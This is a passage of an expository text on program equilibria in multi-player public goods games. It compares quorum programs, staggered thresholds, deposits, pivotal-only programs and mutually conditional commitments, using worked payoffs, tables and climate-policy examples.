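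The players again have to settle who contributes, but the technology fixes how many contributors are needed. Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, count the pure-strategy equilibria for four players. There are 4 when the good needs one contributor, 7 when it needs two, 5 when it needs three and 2 when it needs all four. For ten players and a good that needs eight, the same count gives 46 equilibria, one for each of the 45 possible groups of contributors and one in which nobody contributes. The program game has 969 because the players also choose the threshold.

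In Palfrey and Rosenthal's game, contributions beyond the threshold add nothing, so a group of exactly w is efficient. In the running example, by contrast, every extra contribution raises the players' combined payoff by 3, so a group that stops at eight gives up 6. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* covers goods between these two cases, extending Palfrey and Rosenthal's model to goods that grow with each participant, though by less each time. The paper treats the result as a kind of multi-person prisoner's dilemma, so a condition in the players' programs would still help sustain contributions.

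If seven players pay for a good that needs eight contributors and gives no refunds, they lose their money, whereas seven QUORUM(8) programs would never have paid. A threshold program thus resembles a threshold good with refunds. Palfrey and Rosenthal also study this case, and *Preplay Losing Contracts* assumes refunds in its version of the game. With refunds, a player who contributes alone loses nothing, so the outcome without contributors is no longer a strict equilibrium. It is still a weak one, as all-defect is among players who could submit unanimity programs. Refunds also add equilibria. If the good needs eight contributors and only six contribute, all six get their money back and no single player can change the result. Once enough players have contributed to secure the good, the rest face a prisoner's dilemma in the model of *Preplay Losing Contracts*, much as players do in a quorum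 with slack.

Without refunds, players who cannot read one another have to guess whether they will be pivotal. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, calculates the chance for groups drawn at random from a large population. If a share p of the population contributes and the good needs w contributors in a group of n, a player is pivotal when exactly w − 1 of the other n − 1 contribute, which has the probability

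C(n − 1, w − 1) · p^(w − 1) · (1 − p)^(n − w)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b players out of a. A player gains by contributing only if this probability is higher than the cost x. In groups of ten, its maximum over p is 26% when the good needs five or six contributors, 31% when it needs eight, 39% when it needs nine and 100% when it needs all ten. At a cost of 0.35, contributions can therefore persist if the good needs one, two, nine or ten contributors, but they die out if it needs three to eight. De Jaegher concludes that a more demanding threshold can make cooperation more likely to evolve. But whenever the good needs more than one contributor, all-defect remains stable, so the population also has to start with enough contributors.

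A designer can create a threshold by collecting pledges for an ordinary public good and providing it only if the total reaches a set amount. Reischmann objects that the designer has to choose this amount, and if they misjudge how much people value the good, it may not be provided at all. When players set thresholds themselves, the required number can adjust to what they are willing to do, but the set of equilibria is much larger.

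### How quorum programs compare with other programs

Tennenholtz's theorem covers every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least 1. Quorum programs can reach every such outcome in which each player definitely contributes or definitely withholds. A player who withholds always gets at least 1, and contributors get at least 1 exactly when k·m is at least 1. No other kind of program can sustain a group of one or two contributors, since its members could always switch to defection. Quorum programs ignore the text of the other programs, but reading it would not let them sustain any more of these outcomes.

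Repeated games also have many equilibria. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any average of feasible payoffs that is individually rational. Programs make a similar range of equilibria possible in a game that people play only once, and the players have the same difficulty choosing among them.

Other programs can add outcomes that involve chance. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise independently. If each of ten players contributes with probability one half, each expects 2.5. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues proved a more general theorem for commitments that allow correlated play, in which a shared random draw can coordinate the players' actions. Such a draw could settle who contributes by choosing one of the ten players to stay out. Before the draw, each player would expect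 0.9 · 3.6 + 0.1 · 4.6 = 3.7. This treats everyone equally, but each player still expects less than the 4 they would get if all ten contributed.

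## Why withdrawing a contribution punishes everyone

In all of these equilibria, players keep contributing because others would stop if they didn't. In the linear game, players cannot exclude a defector from the common fund, so they can punish the defector only by contributing less, which also hurts everyone else. In the running example, each withdrawn unit lowers every player's benefit by 0.4, whether or not that player defected. The player who withdraws the unit keeps it and gains a net 0.6.

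Researchers usually study punishments that leave the punisher worse off, such as fining or attacking a free-rider. Cooperators who leave this work to others do better than those who do it, which *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls the second-order free-rider problem. Withdrawing a contribution, by contrast, saves the punisher money but leaves bystanders with less, and the paper considers these side effects devastating.

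According to *When Punishment Pays*, reciprocity works in pairs because there are no bystanders, but it breaks down in larger groups because players cannot retaliate against one defector without further damaging the group's cooperation. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* illustrates the difficulty with three people who repeatedly contribute between 0 and 10. Two of them give 10 and the third gives nothing. In the next round, each of the two could give 10 to match the other cooperator, 0 to match the defector, or 5 as the average. If one gives 5 and the other gives 0, the one who gave 5 is harmed by a punishment meant for the defector. Programs that can read one another avoid this miscoordination, because each program's response is fixed in advance by its author, but withdrawing a contribution still harms bystanders.

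### Why a count is enough

Tennenholtz's general program lists a separate punishment for each player who might deviate. In the linear game, the harshest punishment is for the other nine players to contribute nothing, whoever deviates. All ten entries are therefore the same, and the program doesn't have to identify the deviator.

The same is true of milder punishments. Payoffs depend only on the total in the fund, so if two other players stop contributing, the defector loses 0.8 regardless of which two they are. Knowing who defected would not let the others take away more. A quorum program can therefore deter defection by counting contributors.

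*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) relies on the same untargeted punishment. Each player commits to a target contribution if all the others reach their own targets, and to nothing extra otherwise. If one player falls short, everyone else's extra contributions drop to zero, and no one has to identify the player responsible. Heitzig proves that such commitments can sustain any outcome that leaves no player worse off than they would be without commitments.

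Programs can spread the punishment without counting contributors. Cooper and colleagues point out that programs in a three-player prisoner's dilemma can copy one another in a ring, with each simulating the next player and the last simulating the first. Suppose ten players do this, and each contributes without running a simulation 1% of the time. If one defects, an average of 8.6 of the other nine stop contributing, although only one of them simulates the defector directly. The rest copy players who are passing on the punishment, which is harmless here because the punishment is the same for everyone.

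### A game in which the punisher must know who started

Cooper and colleagues also construct a three-player game where this does not work. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 between players 2 and 3 in either direction. Neither transfer affects player 1's payoff.

If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. The table shows what can happen if player 2 defects instead.

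| Response to player 2's defection | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 3 defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 defects and player 1 punishes player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Player 3 defects and player 1 punishes player 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Either response alone leaves player 2 with 8, still more than 6. Player 2 loses by defecting only if player 3 defects in return and player 1 aims at player 2. If player 1 aims at player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11, as if nobody had responded.

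Simulating a player at random leads to punishing the wrong one half the time. Suppose players 2 and 3 nearly always simulate and copy each other, while player 1 simulates one of them at random and punishes that player for defecting. When player 2 defects, player 3 almost always does too. Player 1 then finds a defection whichever player it simulates, but cannot tell whether that player defected first or copied the other. It punishes each of them half the time, so the transfers cancel out on average. Player 2 gets about 8 and is better off defecting.

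Player 1 cannot deter both player 2 and player 3 by simulating one of them more often. To deter player 2, the probability of simulating player 2 must exceed the probability of simulating player 3 by at least two-thirds, and deterring player 3 requires the reverse. Cooper and colleagues show that punishing whichever player was not simulated fails for similar reasons.

In their solution, each program simulates every player at every earlier level. The deepest simulation that contains a defection shows who defected first. Player 1 punishes that player, and players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has defected. A defector gains 5 but can lose 3 from each of these two responses. If each program ends the simulations with probability e at each level, it detects the defection with probability at least 1 − e. The expected loss is then at least 6 · (1 − e), which exceeds the gain when e is below 1/6.

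### How many others have to stop

Unanimity programs impose the harshest punishment, but a smaller one can be enough. Suppose all n players contribute, and a defection would lead r of the others to stop. The defector would then benefit from n − 1 − r contributions, so defecting does not pay if

1 + m·(n − 1 − r) ≤ m·n

which simplifies to

r ≥ 1/m − 1

With m = 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.5, so two others have to stop. A defector gets 4.2 if one other player stops and 3.8 if two do, compared with 4 for contributing.

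The number of withdrawals needed to deter a defector depends only on how much each one hurts the defector, not on the size of the group. At a marginal return (m) of 0.4, two are enough in a group of ten or a group of a thousand. One is enough when m is 0.75, and four when m is 0.2. In a group of ten with m = 0.11, all nine others have to stop contributing.

The condition also explains the earlier limit of 5/14 on e for COPY-ONE, the program that copies a randomly chosen player. At that value, each of the nine other players stops contributing with probability 1/6 after a defection, so an average of 1.5 players withdraw.

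It also shows why players 2 and 3 need player 1 in the game above. Cooperating costs each of them 8 and returns 3, so m is 3/8, and two other players would have to stop contributing to deter a defector. Only one other player contributes, so withdrawal alone is not enough.

Each withdrawal beyond what deterrence requires adds to the damage. In the running example, the defector loses 0.4 from one more withdrawal. The player who withdraws gains 0.6, but the other eight lose 0.4 each, so the innocent players together lose a net 2.6. They therefore lose 6.5 units for every unit the defector loses.

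### Staggered thresholds

A shared threshold cannot produce a small punishment, because either everyone else stops after a defection or nobody does. Players can make a smaller punishment possible by choosing different thresholds. If three players submit QUORUM(10) and the other seven submit QUORUM(7), all ten contribute and get 4 each.

If one of the three defects, the other two count only nine possible contributors and stop. The seven programs with threshold 7 continue, because exactly seven contributors remain. The defector gets 1 + 0.4 · 7 = 3.8, which is less than the 4 it would get if everyone contributed. The two who stop also get 3.8, which is more than the 3.6 they would have received if both had kept contributing. The seven who continue get 2.8 each. Compared with full contribution, the nine innocent players lose 8.8 in total, 0.2 for each of the two who stop and 1.2 for each of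 the seven who continue.

If one of the seven defects, the result is the same as under unanimity. The three programs with threshold 10 stop contributing. That leaves six programs that need seven contributors, so they stop too. Everyone gets 1, and the nine innocent players lose 3 each, or 27 in total.

This second collapse is larger than deterrence requires. If the seven used a threshold of 6, the three would still stop when one of the seven defected, but the remaining six would continue. The defector would get 3.4, still less than 4, and the innocent players would lose 11.4.

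| Thresholds | Innocent players' loss if one of the three defects | Innocent players' loss if one of the seven defects |
|---|---|---|
| All ten use 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Three use 10, seven use 7 | 8.8 | 27 |
| Three use 10, seven use 6 | 8.8 | 11.4 |

One advantage of the stricter threshold of 7 is that it deters a second defection. Once one of the three has defected, all seven remaining contributors are needed to meet the threshold, so a second defector's payoff would fall from 2.8 to 1. With a threshold of 6, it would rise to 3.4.

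Both staggered designs also deter groups from withdrawing together. A member of a breakaway group who keeps contributing gets less than 4 unless all ten players contribute. If every member stops, all three players with threshold 10 stop too, either because they belong to the group or because their threshold is no longer met. At most seven contributors remain, so each member gets at most 3.8. No group can therefore make all its members better off by withdrawing. Gürdal and colleagues proved the same property for their unanimous agreement.

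The innocent players could lose slightly less if programs recognised who had defected. The programs could then designate two other players to stop contributing in each case, and the innocent players would lose 8.8 whoever defected. Thresholds can't quite achieve this, because all three programs with threshold 10 stop contributing when someone outside the three defects. The innocent players lose another 2.6 from the third withdrawal, which isn't needed to deter anyone.

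### Penalties that hit only the defector

The bystanders would lose much less if the group could penalize only the defector. The table compares the possible responses to one defector in the running example.

| Response | Defector gets | Innocent players lose in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Two others stop | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| All nine others stop | 1.0 | 27 |
| The group excludes the defector from the fund's benefits | 1.0 | 3.6 |
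| The defector forfeits a deposit of 0.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

With exclusion or a deposit, each innocent player loses only the 0.4 they would have received from the defector's contribution. Partial exclusion can be enough. A defector gains 0.6 by keeping the unit and receives 3.6 from the other nine contributions, so withholding a sixth of that 3.6 removes the gain.

Exclusion requires a way to keep a particular player from using the good and a reliable record of who contributed. A club can exclude people who haven't paid, but then the good is no longer public in the sense used here. No country can exclude another from a more stable climate. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* concludes that a deep climate agreement needs added penalties or rewards to make joining and complying worthwhile for every country. Binding threats to withdraw contributions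 could also serve as a penalty in principle, but they are weak when each country receives only a small share of the benefit. If a country gets back 2% of what it or any other country contributes, 49 others making equal contributions would have to stop contributing to cancel out its gain from defecting.

Climate clubs avoid this problem by excluding non-members from free trade instead of from the climate benefit. In the design that Bourany (2024) studies, which closely follows one by Nordhaus, members tax carbon, trade freely with one another and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. The penalty therefore depends on a trading relationship outside the public goods game and on governments that can collect tariffs. It also has limits, since Bourany finds that a club has to accept a lower carbon tax to keep more countries in.

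Deposits require a different kind of outside help. In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, players agree before the game that anyone who defects will give up slightly more than the most they could gain by defecting. In the paper's example, confessing saves a prisoner one year if the other stays silent and five years if the other confesses, so their contract adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. In the linear game, the gain from defecting is always 1 − m, or 0.6 in the running example, so a deposit of 0.7 is enough. If everyone else contributes, a player then gets 3.9 by defecting and 4 by contributing. If everyone else defects, the player gets 0.3 by defecting and 0.4 by contributing.

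Contributing is therefore a dominant strategy once everyone has paid a deposit, and all-defect is no longer an equilibrium. Threats to withdraw can't achieve this, because when nobody contributes there is nothing to withdraw. In *Escaping the tragedy of the commons through targeted punishment*, Johnson (2015) similarly argues that a few punishers who choose their targets well can move a whole population from defection to cooperation.

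The contract needs an outside agent to collect the forfeited money or ensure that it is destroyed. *Preplay Losing Contracts* warns against passing it to other players, since a defector and a recipient might then profit together. In the running example, suppose a defector's forfeited 0.7 goes to one friend who contributes. The defector then has 3.9 and the friend has 4.3, for a total of 8.2, compared with 8 if both had contributed. They can split the extra 0.2 so that both gain. The agent may also have to enforce debts, because some players may be unable to cover the penalty.

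Even with such an agent, players have to be willing to sign. If nine sign and the tenth does not, the tenth can defect without a penalty and get 4.6. If only two sign, the contract makes both contribute, and they get 0.8 each when they could have had 1 without it. Quorum programs with a threshold of at least three would not have contributed in that case. The paper's result for public goods avoids this case by assuming that m is above 1/2, so that two contributors do better than two defectors. To stop players from staying out, the paper suggests that the contract take effect only if everyone signs. This brings back the unanimity condition, so one player who doesn't sign can again leave all ten with 1 each.

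## Tolerating failed contributors without inviting free-riders

Unanimity programs respond to an accident as harshly as to a deliberate defection. Suppose each program independently has a 5% chance of failing because of a crash, a lost message or a programming mistake. A failed program contributes nothing, so its owner keeps the unit. The programs that still work detect the failure and settle on the largest consistent outcome among themselves.

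Suppose each program works independently with a probability of 95%. Ten unanimity programs contribute only if all ten work, which happens with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In a group of a hundred, the probability is about 0.6%. A threshold below the number of players leaves slack, so some programs can fail as long as enough others work. Room for even one failure makes contribution much more likely.

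| Shared threshold | Chance that ten players reach it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 2.80 |
| 9 | 91% | 3.65 |
| 8 | 99% | 3.83 |

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, uses a group of bargainers to show the weakness of requiring unanimity. If all of them stay at the table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Halpern calls this arrangement resilient because no group can gain by leaving. But it is not immune, because immunity requires that players who stick to the plan are not hurt when others depart from it, and here a single departure reduces their payoff from 2 to 0. Halpern notes that players depart from plans for many reasons, including faulty computers, unusual preferences and a poor understanding of the game.

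Under unanimity programs, too, no coalition gains by breaking away, but a single failure lowers the payoff of each of the other nine players by 3. In the linear game, a program that gets everyone to contribute can limit the loss from a failure but not eliminate it, because when one player withholds, the other nine can get at most 32.4 in total, compared with 36 when everyone contributes.

A threshold of 8 looks best on the averages in the table, but those averages are calculated on the assumption that nobody defects on purpose. A quorum program only counts contributors, so it treats a defector the same as a crashed program.

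### When a spare place survives deliberate defection

Suppose nine players submit QUORUM(k), and the tenth must choose between QUORUM(k) and a program that always defects. The tenth player doesn't yet know which programs will fail. If their own program fails, the choice makes no difference, so only the cases where the program works matter.

- If exactly k − 1 of the others work, the player is pivotal. Contributing yields k·m and defecting yields 1, so contributing gains k·m − 1.
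- If at least k of the others work, they reach the quorum by themselves. Contributing then costs the player 1 − m.
- If fewer than k − 1 of the others work, nobody contributes under either choice, and the player gets 1.

The quorum program is therefore at least as good as defection when

P(exactly k − 1 others work) · (k·m − 1) ≥ P(at least k others work) · (1 − m)

In the running example, with a failure rate of 5%, the two sides are as follows.

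| Threshold | Chance of being pivotal | Expected gain from contributing | Chance that the others suffice | Expected cost of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.630 | 1.891 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.299 | 0.776 | 0.630 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 0.138 | 0.929 | 0.557 |

When contributors fail at this rate, a threshold of 9 out of 10 players deters defection. Without failures, even that threshold invites defection, because the group can still meet it with one player missing. With failures, a defector risks being the second player missing, which would leave the group short. This risk isn't enough to deter defection at a threshold of 8, where the group can spare two players.

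A similar condition applies to goods that exist only when enough people contribute. Spiller and Bolle trace that condition to Anthony Downs's 1957 discussion of whether to vote. In the linear game, though, an unnecessary contribution still returns m to the contributor, who therefore loses only 1 − m.

The pivotal condition also sets a minimum failure rate for each number of spare places. With ten players and m = 0.4, the minimum is 2.5% for one spare place, 11.3% for two, and 23.3% for three.

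Greater reliability can therefore make everyone worse off. If the failure rate falls from 5% to 2%, a shared threshold of 9 no longer deters defection, and the players have to return to unanimity. Their chance of success drops from 91% to 82%, and their average payoff from 3.65 to 3.45. Unanimity matches the earlier success rate only once the failure rate falls below about 0.9%.

Larger groups can tolerate more failed contributors. With a hundred players and m = 0.4, the condition allows nine spare places, and the group reaches its threshold of 91 about 97% of the time. A player in such a group is rarely pivotal, but gains 35.4 from contributing when pivotal, compared with 2.6 in the group of ten. Much of this advantage comes from holding m fixed as the group grows. If m is instead 0.04, so that full contribution still pays each player 4, the condition allows only five spare places, and the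 success rate is 62%.

These figures assume that programs fail independently. If a single shared fault stops all ten programs 5% of the time and they otherwise all work, a threshold of 10 succeeds 95% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 9 does not improve that rate, and it encourages defection because no player is ever pivotal.

A player who defects against nine copies of QUORUM(9) takes a risk that researchers in distributed computing have also studied. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) considers computers that have to agree on a value although some may crash, each controlled by a self-interested agent. The paper's protocol tolerates a fixed number of crashes and aborts if an agent detects more. Pretending to crash to influence the result may be worthwhile for an agent if real crashes are rare. If they are common, the pretence is likely to push the apparent number of crashes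 over the limit and leave everyone without an agreement.

Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2019), in *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains*, find a related trade-off in committees that vote on new blocks of transactions. Some members are malicious, while others are self-interested and would rather avoid the effort of checking a block. If there are enough malicious members to reach the threshold alone, the committee accepts invalid blocks. A higher threshold prevents this but adds an equilibrium in which no block ever passes. In the equilibrium where the committee accepts only valid blocks, self-interested members check blocks because they are pivotal, meaning the committee might accept an invalid block if they didn't. In a public goods game, a threshold that is too low invites free-riding instead, but players also contribute because they are pivotal.

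### Programs that contribute only when pivotal

The strongest objection to slack is that defection is not the only alternative to a quorum program. A quorum program has to find out how many others contribute, and another program can put the same information to better use:

```
PIVOTAL-ONLY(k)
  others = number of other players who contribute
  if others + 1 == k:
      contribute 1
  else:
      contribute 0
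```

This program differs from QUORUM(k) only in replacing "at least k" with "exactly k". It contributes when the quorum would fail without it and withholds when the others can meet the quorum on their own.

Against nine copies of QUORUM(9), PIVOTAL-ONLY(9) never does worse than a tenth copy would. If exactly eight of the others work, both programs contribute and get 3.6. If fewer work, both withhold and get 1. If all nine work, PIVOTAL-ONLY(9) withholds and gets 4.6, whereas QUORUM(9) would contribute and get 4. All nine work 63% of the time, so switching to PIVOTAL-ONLY(9) raises the average payoff by 0.378, which is the expected cost of contributing in the pivotal condition. PIVOTAL-ONLY(9) avoids that cost and keeps the whole gain of 0.776.

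Ten copies of QUORUM(9) are therefore not an equilibrium if programs can see failures before they act. The same argument applies to any shared threshold that leaves slack, because whenever more programs work than the threshold requires, each of them can withhold its contribution without stopping the others from contributing. The pivotal condition allowed slack only because a defector had to decide before knowing which programs would fail.

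Barasz and colleagues describe a similar program for two players, called PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, since cooperating would gain it nothing. A quorum program with slack also cooperates despite a single defector, so a program like PrudentBot could defect against it too.

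Two PrudentBots nevertheless cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) generalises the program to a family with an adjustable parameter and shows that any two members cooperate and form an equilibrium. Two pivotal-only programs with a threshold of 2 can also cooperate, because each is pivotal. In a group of n players, PIVOTAL-ONLY(n) and QUORUM(n) behave identically, since a program can never count more than n − 1 others. The conflict arises only when the threshold is below the number of players.

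For example, suppose eight players submit QUORUM(9), two submit PIVOTAL-ONLY(9), and all ten programs work. The eight need one more contributor. If one of the two contributes, the other should withhold, but their code doesn't determine which one contributes. There are two outcomes with nine contributors and no largest consistent outcome. As in the earlier game of chicken, each of the two players would rather the other contributed.

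The procedures that worked well for quorum programs can now produce the worst result. In simulations with shared random numbers, every program contributes at the deepest level. One level up, the two pivotal-only programs each count nine other contributors and withhold. At the next level, they each count eight others and contribute again, but each quorum program counts only eight contributors, including itself, and withholds. At every level above that, no program contributes. If each level has a 1% chance of being the deepest, this happens 97% of the time.

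Searching for proofs doesn't help either. Each pivotal-only program would need a proof that the other withholds before it contributed. If both use the same axioms, neither can find one, so both withhold and the quorum isn't met.

A single pivotal-only program causes less trouble. Alongside nine copies of QUORUM(9), it serves as a reserve that contributes only if one of them fails, so the group still reaches its threshold 91% of the time. A second player who switches to PIVOTAL-ONLY(9) risks the collapse just described, which might suggest that a group of one reserve and nine regular contributors is stable.

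But the reserve also replaces players who withhold on purpose. Suppose one of the nine switches to a program that withholds whenever all the other programs are working. The reserve then counts eight contributors and steps in, so the player who switched gets 4.6 instead of 3.6. Limiting the reserve to crashes would prevent this, but the reserve would then have to distinguish a crash from a refusal.

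One way to protect slack is to restrict which programs players may submit. Heitzig's mechanism, for example, accepts only commitments that never fall when the others contribute more. PIVOTAL-ONLY(9) breaks this rule because it contributes alongside eight others but stops when a ninth joins. Any permitted program that contributes alongside eight others must also contribute alongside nine, so a player can't gain from being pivotal without sometimes contributing when it isn't needed. QUORUM(9) is again a best reply to nine copies of itself, as long as players choose their programs before they know who will fail.

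The rule doesn't help if a player chooses after learning that the other nine programs work, because that player can submit a permitted program that always defects. Halpern and Vilaça prove a similar result for their own problem. If even one agent may crash, no fair protocol removes the incentive to deviate in every possible pattern of failures. A protocol is fair if each agent's preferred value has at least a 1/n chance of winning.

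Their proof considers a case where one agent prefers the value 1 and all the others prefer 0. Suppose the first agent crashes after sending a last message that keeps 1 possible. The recipient can guarantee 0 by pretending the message never arrived, but it can do so safely only if it knows the pattern of failures. When agents know only the probabilities of different patterns, and these satisfy certain conditions, an equilibrium exists that tolerates up to n − 2 crashes. Uncertainty about failures therefore supports cooperation in both settings. Heitzig leaves open how robust his mechanism is when players are unsure of one another's ability to commit.

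An ordinary program game has no operator who could reject a submission, but programs that read source code could enforce such a rule themselves. Each could contribute only if all ten submitted programs are quorum programs and at least nine of them work. A player who submitted PIVOTAL-ONLY(9) would then get 1. Reading the code helps here because it distinguishes a program designed to withhold from one that has crashed, though it adds nothing when programs never fail. But programs must recognise acceptable code written by strangers, which brings back some of the fragility of copy-checking. The check also misses players who deliberately make a sound program crash.

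### Players who are known to stay out

Some players may be certain to contribute nothing, for instance because their programs always defect. If a group of ten contains two such players, the other eight can still get 3.2 each by using a threshold of 8.

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues mention an even simpler remedy for their committees, which would be to bar malicious members if they could be identified in advance. This doesn't work for a public good, because the two defectors benefit even if the group doesn't count them.

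The remaining players can still fail by accident. If each of the eight fails 5% of the time, a threshold of 8 succeeds only 66% of the time, while a threshold of 7 succeeds 94% of the time. Allowing this one failure just meets the pivotal condition, with an expected gain of 0.463 against a cost of 0.419. If a third player is certain to defect, allowing one failure among the remaining seven no longer meets the condition, because the expected gain falls to 0.325 and the cost rises to 0.441. All seven must then contribute, which happens 70% of the time. Stubborn defectors therefore reduce the number of accidental failures the group can tolerate, in addition to withholding their own contributions.

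Lowering the threshold also rewards stubborn players. Suppose all ten players are willing to contribute at first, and the group lowers its threshold by one whenever someone credibly refuses. The first player to refuse gets 4.6 instead of 4, the second gets 4.2 instead of 3.6, and the third gets 3.8 instead of 3.2. Each player gains 0.6 by refusing, the same amount as by defecting in the game without programs.

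Players keep refusing to contribute until only three contributors remain, the smallest group that can sustain itself. Even the seven free-riders then get only 2.2 each, when they could have had 4.

A program that reads the others and sets its threshold to the number of willing players would have the same effect automatically. It deters nobody from refusing while more than three players are willing, though its author might see it as a flexible version of unanimity. To deter refusals, the group has to fix its threshold before players decide whether to refuse. But if one player really can't contribute, each of the other nine gets 1 under the old threshold, instead of the 3.6 they would get under a threshold of 9.

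The group could instead lower its threshold only for players who cannot contribute. If it could verify every crash, the working programs could require unanimity among themselves whenever at least three worked. The average payoff would be about 3.85, the most that ten players with a 5% failure rate can achieve, and every contributor would be pivotal. But a player who could fake a crash would get 4.6 when everyone else contributed, so the arrangement depends on reliable verification.

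### Being exploited and being free-ridden on

A contributor is exploited if it ends up worse off than if nobody had contributed. It is merely free-ridden on if it ends up better off than that, but worse off than a player who withheld.

A quorum program that counts correctly avoids exploitation if its threshold is at least 1/m (3 or more in the running example). Free-riding is harder to prevent. With nine contributors and one defector, each contributor gets 3.6, which is much better than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed but less than the defector's 4.6.

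In the two-player game with m = 0.75, anyone who is free-ridden on is also exploited, because a lone contributor gets only 0.75. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Applied literally to ten players, this definition would rule out every threshold except 10. QUORUM(9) would count as exploitable even though its contributors never get less than 3.6.

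Reischmann uses "exploitable" in yet another sense, measuring the loss relative to the current outcome. In one of his examples, five players with a marginal return of 0.4 have thresholds of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 6, so the first four contribute and get 1.6 each. If the first player lowers its threshold to 3, nothing changes immediately, but the second player can then stop contributing and get 2.2, while the remaining three contributors fall to 1.2. The first player's new threshold is exploitable by Reischmann's definition, even though 1.2 is still more than the player would get if nobody contributed.

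Exploitation is a greater danger when players have to contribute before they know whether enough others will, as with threshold goods that give no refunds. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) models such a project, in which each player invests everything or nothing. If the project needs nine of ten players and each fails to invest 5% of the time, a player who does invest has a 7% chance of ending up with nothing.

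Defectors can also exploit programs that act on simulations, but only slightly. Against nine defectors, a simulating program that contributes without checking 1% of the time gets 0.4 instead of 1 when it doesn't check, for an average loss of 0.006.

Thresholds of 9 and 10 both prevent exploitation, so the choice between them depends on how much free-riding and how many failures the players can tolerate. Staggered thresholds, which limit how many players stop after a defection, are a third option. The table compares the three designs at a failure rate of 5%. The last column shows a player's maximum average gain from switching to a program that has information about all failures before it acts.

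| Thresholds | Chance that anyone contributes | Average payoff | Lowest payoff for a contributor | Most players who benefit without contributing | Gain from seeing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten use 10 | 60% | 2.80 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten use 9 | 91% | 3.65 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Three use 10, seven use 6 | 96% | 3.47 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.06 |

Unanimity completely protects contributors from free-riding, but 40% of the time it leaves them with nothing to share. A shared threshold of 9 gives the highest average payoff and lets at most one player benefit without contributing. It is the best of the three if players must choose between quorum programs and defection before they know who will fail.

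When programs can see failures, the staggered design does better than a shared threshold of 9 because it leaves much less incentive to withhold. If all ten programs work, anyone who withholds makes at least two others stop, so a pivotal-only program has nothing to gain in the most common case. It can gain only after particular failures. For example, if one of the three programs with threshold 10 fails, seven contributors remain where six would be enough, so one of them can withhold safely.

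Mixing thresholds burdens the players unequally. When someone fails, the three programs with a threshold of 10 stop contributing, and their players benefit from whatever the other seven still contribute. A player whose program works has an expected payoff of 3.70 with a threshold of 10 and 3.40 with a threshold of 6. Each player would therefore prefer the higher threshold, and the players would have to agree on which three get it.

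Failures also change which staggered design is best. Without failures, a threshold of 7 for the group of seven has the advantage of deterring a second defection. With a failure rate of 5%, three programs with threshold 10 and seven with threshold 7 are no longer an equilibrium. If one of the seven fails, nobody contributes, so one of the three can raise its average payoff by 0.42 by switching to a threshold of 7 and replacing the failed contributor. If the seven have a threshold of 6 instead, the other six still contribute when one fails, and no player gains by switching to another quorum program or to defection.

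## Continuous contributions: partial responses and matching the minimum

All-or-nothing programs can soften a punishment only by having fewer players stop contributing. When players can contribute any amount between 0 and 1, everyone can cut back a little instead. Players can also tie their contributions to a common level, so they don't have to decide who stays out.

### Commitments that rise with the others' contributions

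In Heitzig's mechanism, each player i submits a conditional commitment function cᵢ. The function gives the most that player i will contribute, and it may never fall when the others contribute more. A profile, meaning a list of everyone's contributions, is feasible if no player contributes more than they offered:

aᵢ ≤ cᵢ(the others' contributions), for every player i

The mechanism carries out the largest feasible profile, which always exists because the functions never decrease. Every player contributes exactly their limit in that profile, because anyone below their limit could contribute more without breaking another player's condition. The mechanism therefore selects the largest consistent outcome, as elimination does for quorum programs.

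*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* gives an example with four countries. Country A passes a law promising half of all global emission cuts, up to 10 gigatonnes of carbon a year. Countries B, C and D each promise 8 if the global total reaches 30. The largest feasible profile is 10, 8, 8 and 8, totaling 34, and it becomes binding without a treaty. If D could promise only 3, the total would reach at most 29, so B, C and D would owe nothing. A would then owe half of its own cuts, which is possible only if it cuts nothing.

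The promises can also cover different kinds of action. Heitzig reconstructs the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn, where participants made at least 22 demands of one another, and finds that eight commitments would have produced the same deal. For example, France would have cut tariffs if Germany raised its growth, and Germany would have raised its growth if the United Kingdom cut tariffs. Six of the eight concessions formed a closed loop, so withdrawing one would have cancelled all six.

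Laws are one way to make such commitments binding. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) propose using smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that nobody can change once they are in place. Each player submits a function and a deposit that caps their contribution. A coordinating contract then computes a consistent outcome, pays the contributions and returns the rest.

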